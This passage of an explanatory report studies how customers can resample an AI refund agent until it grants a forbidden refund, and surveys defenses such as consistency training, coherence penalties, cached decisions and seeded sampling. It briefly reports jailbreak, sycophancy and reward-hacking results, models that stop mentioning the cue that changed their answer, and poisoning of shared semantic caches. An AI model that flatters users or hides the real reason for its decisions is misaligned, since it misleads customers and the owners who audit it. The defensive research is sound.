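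By that reasoning, training would probably remove a forbidden refund that the agent grants in 2% of sessions, but it could reinforce a misread return deadline that leads the agent to grant a refund in 60% of sessions. Majority answers don't fully explain the experimental results, though, because training on a single answer per prompt, with no selection, often reduced reward hacking as much as choosing the best of several. Africa and Mani think the main cause is a more general shift in the text that the models learn from. Consistency training also raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the base versions of Llama but hardly changed it in the versions trained to follow instructions, which are closer to what a shop would use.

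An owner can't detect an entrenched mistake by measuring agreement. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), which compares models' answers in different languages, sorts pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is correct. A shop could sort its model's answers to 100 pairs of wordings the same way, before and after training.

| | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Pairs that agree | Wrong answers |
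|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 15 | 5 | 85% | 12.5% |
| After training | 82 | 0 | 18 | 100% | 18% |

After training, the agent's answers agree perfectly, but more of them are wrong. The owner therefore needs some requests for which a person has already decided the right answer.

### Penalties for incoherent answers

Consistency can also mean that a model's answers to different questions fit together. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalties that measure how far a model's answers are from fitting a probability distribution, a utility function or both. Developers could use these penalties to evaluate models or add them to a training objective. They wouldn't need to know the correct answers, because the penalties only compare the model's answers with each other.

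The penalty for probabilities uses de Finetti's theorem, so it is zero exactly when no Dutch book exists. A bettor chooses a stake b_i on each event i, which is positive to bet on the event and negative to bet against it. The penalty is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee when the sizes of the stakes add up to at most $1:

L = max over stakes of [min over outcomes of Σ b_i × (1_i − p_i)]

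where p_i is the stated probability and 1_i is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

For example, suppose the shop's agent says there is a 60% chance that a returned laptop works and a 50% chance that it doesn't. Filbry and colleagues use the same two probabilities to illustrate a Dutch book. The bettor's profit is

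- 0.4b₁ − 0.5b₂ if the laptop works
- −0.6b₁ + 0.5b₂ if it doesn't.

With a stake of −$0.50 on each event, the bettor gains 5 cents either way. The average of the two profits, weighted by 55% and 45%, is −0.05b₁ − 0.05b₂, which can't exceed 5 cents. The smaller profit can't exceed this average, so no other stakes guarantee a larger profit, and L = 0.05. The weights are also the closest coherent probabilities, each five points below the stated figure. If the agent lowered the first probability to 50%, L would be zero.

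For spending decisions, Andrews uses what economists call the critical cost efficiency index, which equals 1 when a utility function can explain the choices, apart from certain exact ties. The penalty is 1 minus the index. The consumer described earlier, who buys more of whichever good costs more, spends $5 each time when the other bundle would cost $4, so the index is 4/5 and the penalty is 0.2. A third penalty is based on whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function can together explain a series of investment choices.

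Andrews doesn't train a model with these penalties, so their effect on behavior is unknown. There may also be little to correct in simple spending decisions. He cites a 2023 study by Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong in which GPT-3.5's average index was above 0.997 in all four areas tested.

### Coherent answers that still vary

An agent can have no penalty in any session and still lose money across sessions. In the earlier rain-ticket example, L is zero in every session, even though a trader can buy a ticket for 40 cents in one session and sell it back for 60 cents in another.

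The penalty does detect this if the developer combines answers from both sessions. If the model puts the chance of rain at 40% in one session and 60% in the other, the bettor can put 50 cents on each side and be certain to gain 10 cents, so L = 0.10. Andrews argues that differences between answers to different descriptions of the same problem should count as violations. To protect against resampling, the developer should also include repeated answers to the same description.

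The spending penalty can miss random variation. Suppose an agent has $100 to invest at fixed prices and puts it all into shares in half of its sessions and all into bonds in the other half. Every choice is consistent with a utility function that ranks the two equally, so the penalty is zero. A seller who earns a commission on the shares could still keep asking until the agent buys them. None of these penalties applies directly to a refund request, because the agent states no probability and has no budget to divide.

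Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, study another kind of coherence. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times within one conversation and tracked the probability of each option. A coherent forecaster's probabilities should form a martingale, meaning the expected future probability equals the current one. On average, the model's probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled.

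Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt largely removed this drift. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned models with a loss that penalizes the drift, and report that this reduced it without reducing accuracy. Their method stabilizes the probabilities but doesn't make the answers more alike. For example, an agent that has a 2% chance of granting a refund every time, regardless of its earlier answers, already meets the martingale condition.

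### What the model may lose

Training a model to repeat specific answers can make its text less varied. Irpan and colleagues noticed that Gemini's refusals were more direct and uniform after BCT, while after ACT its responses were more likely to include an explanation. They suggest that BCT leads to lower-entropy responses, but they base this on reading examples and did not measure it. A shop needs little variety in refund decisions, but it might want more varied text if the same model also writes product descriptions.

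BCT can also hide the reason for a mistake. After Imran and colleagues trained models with BCT, the models became much less likely to mention a cue when it changed their answer. The recorded answers came from prompts without the cue, so the training penalized any mention of it. Rate matching mostly avoided this problem. If a refund agent makes an exception because the customer sounded upset, the owner will find it harder to spot and correct the mistake when the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the cause.

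Variation between answers also helps show when the agent is uncertain. Suppose 60% of a certain kind of borderline claim are valid, the agent can't tell which, and it grants 60% of them at random. It decides correctly 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). After consistency training it might grant them all and be right 60% of the time, but five samples would now agree on every claim. A rule that sends split votes to staff would no longer catch these cases, and the shop would pay every invalid claim.

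The agent could still state its confidence separately. Pres and colleagues describe training a model to predict its chance of answering correctly, with the developer comparing each prediction with the model's accuracy over repeated samples. This training requires known correct answers. Andrews points out that probabilities can be perfectly coherent and still badly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often events happen.

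### What a persistent customer could still gain

None of these experiments measured how often someone could get a favorable answer by repeating an ordinary offer in fresh sessions, so Irpan and colleagues' results give only a rough idea of the possible effect. BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini by a factor of about 23. If training reduced the refund agent's p by the same factor, p would fall from 2% to about 0.09%, and a customer's chance of succeeding at least once in fifty sessions would fall from 64% to about 4%. A customer who kept trying would need about 1,170 attempts on average, which would cost $23 and still leave an expected profit of $27.

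The sycophancy results suggest a smaller effect. BCT reduced the share of questions on which Gemma 3 27B followed the user's wrong suggestion from 32% to about 20%. A similar proportional reduction would leave the refund agent's p at about 1.3% and the customer's chance of succeeding at least once in fifty sessions at nearly half.

Consistency training therefore helps reduce p but is unreliable as the only defense. It suits mistakes that the agent makes rarely and that the owner can remove from the training data. It also works well with voting. If training lowers p to 0.2% for every wording, a majority vote over five samples lowers the chance of a mistake to about one in 12 million. For a mistake the agent usually makes, the owner should correct the policy or the recorded answers before training, because voting won't help afterward.

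## Cached answers and reproducible draws

Even a well-trained agent may occasionally grant a forbidden refund, and a customer can keep opening new sessions until it does. The shop can prevent this by storing the agent's first decision and returning it whenever the request is repeated, or by fixing the random numbers so that the agent decides the same way again. Both methods require the shop to define which requests count as the same, which is the hard part.

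### Three designs

The simplest design is an exact-match store.

1. The shop's software turns each request into a key, such as the order number and the type of request.
2. It looks for that key in a database that all sessions share.
3. If it finds the key, it returns the stored decision without asking the agent.
4. If it doesn't, the agent decides, and the software saves the decision before the customer sees it.

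Caching decisions works with any model, because it needs nothing special from the software that runs the model. But the database has to handle simultaneous requests. Otherwise, a customer who opens fifty sessions at once could get fifty draws before the database saves the first decision. The payment system also has to record each refund, or a stored "grant" could pay out every time the customer asks.

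A semantic cache tries to recognize requests that have the same meaning. An embedding model converts each request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cache finds the stored request whose vector points in the most similar direction and returns its answer if the similarity score is above a threshold, such as 0.97 out of 1. Otherwise, the language model answers and the cache stores the result. This design works with any language model, but it needs an embedding model and a well-chosen threshold.

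The third design needs no storage. When a decoder samples tokens, it uses a sequence of pseudo-random numbers that depends entirely on a starting number, the seed. The shop can compute the seed from the request:

seed = HMAC(secret, key)

HMAC is a standard keyed hash, a function that uses a secret to turn any text into a fixed-length number that nobody can predict without the secret. The same text and secret always give the same seed, and therefore the same random numbers. The secret matters because a customer who could compute the seeds might test requests on a copy of the model and send only one that works.

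### What a seed needs from the inference software

Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed controls only the sampling. Token probabilities can still shift slightly with server traffic, as they do at temperature zero, so the same random number may select a different token. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes the same problem in image generators.

Rounding differences rarely matter if the decision is a single token. If rounding moves the chance of a grant from 2.0% to 2.1%, the decision changes only when the random number falls between those values, which happens for about one order in a thousand. In a long passage of reasoning, there are many more points where a small difference can change the text.

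A long answer can be repeated exactly only if the whole system is reproducible. *Vosti* (2026) explains that the low-level calculations must not depend on the batch, and that the scheduler and memory must give them the same input each time. *CoRun* (2026) also ties the random number generator's state to each request, so other users' requests can't affect it.

Making output deterministic used to slow the model down considerably. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. Newer methods slow it down much less. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular inference programs.

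An owner who rents a model from a provider can use this design only if the provider accepts a seed and guarantees reproducible results. Even with reproducible results, a new model version or a change to the agent's instructions alters the probabilities, so some refused customers would get a different answer if they asked again, unless the owner had stored the original decision.

### The choice of key

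All three designs depend on what the shop includes in the key. The table assumes that the agent grants a forbidden refund 2% of the time, whatever the wording, and that the shop stores its decisions.

| Key | How a customer gets a new draw | Chance in 50 attempts | Effect on other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Changes a word | 64% | None |
| Account and request type | Opens a new account | 64% | A second order gets the first order's answer |
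| Order number and request type | Asks for a different type of refund | 2% for each type | None |
| Order number | Can't | 2% | A later valid claim gets the old refusal |
| Request type | Can't | 2% | Everyone gets the first customer's answer |

The order number and request type make a good cache key for refunds. Suppose a customer asks to return order 48213 late, and the agent refuses. The software stores the refusal under "48213, late return". If the customer rewords the message or writes from another account, the order number is still the same, so the software returns the stored refusal. The customer's expected profit falls from $49 to 98 cents, because they now pay two cents for a single 2% chance of $50.

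A customer could still describe the same return as faulty goods, a missing parcel or a goodwill request. If there are eight request types and each has a 2% chance of success, a customer who tries them all has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once. The shop should keep the list short and check the type against its own records where it can.

Price quotes have no order number, so the key has to describe the item. If the laptop shop uses serial numbers as keys, a reseller can get quotes for a hundred identical laptops and buy the most underpriced one for about $50 less than its value. With a key based on the model and condition, all hundred laptops get the same quote, and the reseller gains only about $8 on average. Adding the date to the key would give the reseller a new draw every day, and after thirty days the best quote would be about $41 too low on average.

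### Structured fields and free text

If the seed is keyed only to the order number but the agent still reads the customer's message, the customer can improve the odds of a refund by trying different wordings. Suppose the agent decides with a single token. The decoder then grants the refund if a random number u, fixed by the seed, is below p_w, the chance of a grant for wording w. A customer who tries many wordings succeeds if u is below the highest p_w among them.

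The next table applies this to the three constructed agents from earlier, each with an average p of 2%. The customer uses a new random wording in each of fifty sessions.

| Chance of a grant | New draw each time | Seed from order number | Stored decision for order number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every wording | 64% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% for one wording in ten, otherwise 0% | 64% | 20% | 2% |
| 100% for one wording in fifty, otherwise 0% | 64% | 64% | 2% |

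Fixing the seed removes the variation from sampling but not from wording. It helps even less if the agent reasons at length before deciding, because a new wording changes the text and the same random numbers then select different tokens.

The shop can avoid this by splitting the decision into two steps. One model call reads the message and fills in a form with the order number and request type. The software adds the purchase date, price and delivery date from the shop's records. A second call, or ordinary code, decides from the form without seeing the message. The wording can then affect the decision only through the order number and request type, because the rest of the form comes from records the customer can't edit. The agent can still write its reply in its own words, as long as the reply doesn't change the decision.

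*A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an exact cache, keyed on the text of a query, finds a match for a free-text query only when someone repeats it exactly. In *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025), an exact cache found no matches in a test with 10,000 synthetic prompts about buying items. GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, found some, but all of them were wrong. The paper's own method, which looks for the details that vary between similar prompts, answered over 97% of the prompts from the cache, with about 2% wrong. Its hit rate fell to 84% when the verbs varied too.

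### How often semantic caches are wrong

A semantic cache can return the answer to a different question (a false hit) or fail to match a repeated request (a false miss). Published hit and error rates vary widely.

*InstCache* (2024) tested GPTCache on real chat prompts and used another language model to judge the matches, while *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) tested its own system on customer questions.

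| Requests | Answered from the cache | Wrong matches among those |
|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts, threshold 0.90 (*InstCache*) | 22.0% | 29.9% |
| Chat prompts, threshold 0.95 (*InstCache*) | 17.7% | 33.6% |
| Orders and shipping (*GPT Semantic Cache*) | 68.8% | 3.8% |
| Shopping questions (*GPT Semantic Cache*) | 61.6% | 3.2% |

A stricter threshold didn't help in the chat test. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) explains that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily, so a single threshold either lets through too many errors or finds little more than exact matches. In one comparison, *MeanCache* (2024) had 89 false hits and GPTCache had 233, but GPTCache recognized more of the true repeats.

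In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) set limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on the share of all queries that could get a wrong answer. Caches with fixed thresholds between 0.97 and 0.99 exceeded these limits in about a third or more of the tests, by a factor of up to 10.3. On web search queries, they answered only 9% to 23% from the cache, although 70% of those queries had a paraphrase elsewhere in the data. The team's own system stayed within every limit, but with a 1% limit it answered only 7% of the search queries from the cache.

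When a request misses the cache, the model answers again. This is harmless for most services, but it gives a customer who is resampling a new draw. If reworded refund requests missed the cache as often as the order and shipping questions did (31% of the time), fifty attempts would give about a 27% chance of a refund. The miss rate for refund requests could be lower, because some of the order and shipping misses were probably new questions, or higher, because an exploiter would choose wordings unlike the earlier ones.

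Caches that control their errors can make this worse. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed threshold with a user-set limit on errors. To learn which matches are safe, the cache sends some requests to the model even when it has a likely match. According to Cui and colleagues, it returns a stored answer only after comparing it with at least four new ones. A customer who repeated a refund request would therefore get at least five draws, with about a 10% chance of success, before the cache offered any protection.

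### Security of semantic caches

Sharing a semantic cache among customers also creates a new risk, because an attacker can try to make it store a harmful answer and return it to other people. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, argue that this weakness is inherent, because a key that matches similar requests can't also resist deliberate false matches. An ordinary hash doesn't match similar requests, because changing one character changes the whole result.

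Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that an added condition can change the correct answer while barely changing the embedding. For example, a request to return an item on day 31 has almost the same embedding as one on day 30, but the shop should refuse the later one. Their defense, which checks parts of the stored request separately, blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of harmful entries but also rejected 5% of legitimate matches. *LaCache* (2026) also checks the start of the response.

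Even without an attacker, a shop's agent can grant a forbidden refund by chance, and a shared semantic cache may then give the same answer to other customers with similar requests. Including the order number in the cache key limits the mistake to that order.

### Repeated questions to private databases

Privacy researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. A database can protect people by adding random noise to its answers, but someone who asks the same question many times can average out the noise.

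*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) gives the example of a survey that asks a sensitive yes-or-no question. Respondents flip coins in secret and give the true answer only 75% of the time, so one answer reveals little. But if the same person answers 100 times with new coin flips and says "yes" 75 times, the chance that their true answer is "no" is about 1 in 10^24.

RAPPOR, which Google used in its Chrome browser, solves this with a permanent randomized response. The user's software draws a noisy version of the true value once, stores it, and bases all later reports on it. It also adds fresh noise to each report, so nobody can use the stored version to track the user. Even someone who collects unlimited reports learns only the stored noisy version. *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) describes several later methods that use the same idea.

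Erlingsson and colleagues warn that storing answers fully protects the true value only if that value stays the same or its changes are unrelated to each other. If users reported their age in days every day, the reports would eventually reveal it. A shop would make a similar mistake by putting "days since purchase" in its key, because a customer could come back each day for a new draw. The purchase date is safer because it never changes.

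Diffix, a commercial system for querying private databases, generated its noise from seeds instead of storing past answers. *Diffix-Birch* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier proposal by Denning and colleagues to compute the seed from the query, so that the same query always gets the same noise. An analyst could get around this by adding a condition that excludes no one, such as "age below 1,000", and changing the number each time to get new noise.

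Diffix therefore gave each condition in a query its own "sticky noise". For a condition such as "department = CS", the system generated the noise from a secret and a hash of the table name, column name and value. The condition added the same noise in every query, so an analyst couldn't average it out by varying the other conditions. Another layer of noise depended on which people the query selected.

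Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) showed in *When the Signal is in the Noise* that related queries could still reveal private facts. They compared pairs of queries that selected the same people only if the target had a particular private attribute. Most of the noise canceled out only if the two groups were the same. Adding redundant conditions produced new samples to compare. On four real datasets, they correctly inferred the private attribute for 87% to 97% of the people they tested. A more efficient version needed at most 32 queries per person and was 91.7% accurate on the 55.4% of people it targeted.

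The redundant conditions would have been difficult to detect. Gadotti and colleagues explain that the system would probably have to run each query with and without every condition, and that removing the redundant ones could itself reveal information. They suggest allowing fewer kinds of query, charging for queries or delaying them, and monitoring what users ask. Francis and colleagues found that the first version of Diffix, which accepted only very simple conditions, was easier to protect against rewording than the later one.

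The refund shop can apply the same lesson by using a short form, which gives customers fewer ways to reword the same question than free text does. But a customer needs only one grant, whereas the analyst needs enough samples to estimate a hidden fact, so even a few new draws can cost the shop money. Adding fresh noise each time, as RAPPOR does for each report, would therefore be a bad idea for refunds. The shop can also publish its policy and openly correct a mistake, whereas the database has to keep the true answer secret. The leak in Diffix came from noise that depended on private data, which a refund seed doesn't need.

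### First mistakes, changed facts and appeals

A stored decision can make a mistake permanent. If the agent refuses an honest customer's valid claim, the customer gets the same answer however often they ask, whereas a fresh session would usually correct the mistake.

*Many Steps into One* (2026) shows that a cache can repeat a model's errors. In its tests, the model was right only 8% to 38% of the time, and 62% to 92% of the answers from a vCache-style cache were wrong. The cache's error limit didn't prevent this, because it counted an answer as an error only when it differed from the model's.

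Since the agent decides only once for each key, the shop can use extra compute to make that decision more carefully, for example by taking a majority vote over several samples. Voting wouldn't fix the misread return deadline, but the owner could find and correct the affected refunds in a single list of stored decisions.

Stored decisions can also become outdated, since a carrier may confirm that it delivered the parcel late or the shop may change its policy. *Many Steps into One* found that a cache with looser matching answered about 85% of queries, but 100 to 536 answers in every 10,000 were out of date. A cache that stored only verified answers and deleted them when notified of a change served almost no outdated answers, but it answered only 13% of queries directly.

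Automatic expiry would work poorly for refunds, because each expired refusal would give the customer a new draw. The shop should reopen a case only when a relevant fact in its records changes or the customer supplies a new document. If it accepts three kinds of document and each leads to a new decision, a customer with a forbidden request has up to four draws and about an 8% chance of getting it approved. A customer without a new document can still ask for a human review.

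Storing answers also doesn't lower the chance of success on the first attempt, and a customer could test stories on cheap orders before using the best one on an expensive order.

For decisions about a specific order, invoice or application, an exact store with a structured key is the strongest of the four remedies against resampling. It returns the same answer to all fifty attempts without changing the model. A seed is a reasonable alternative if the owner controls the inference software and the agent sees only structured fields. A semantic cache can save money on general questions, but it is too easy to bypass or manipulate to be used for refund decisions. In an open-ended negotiation, where each message can propose new terms, there may be no suitable key, and the owner has to rely on price limits outside the model.
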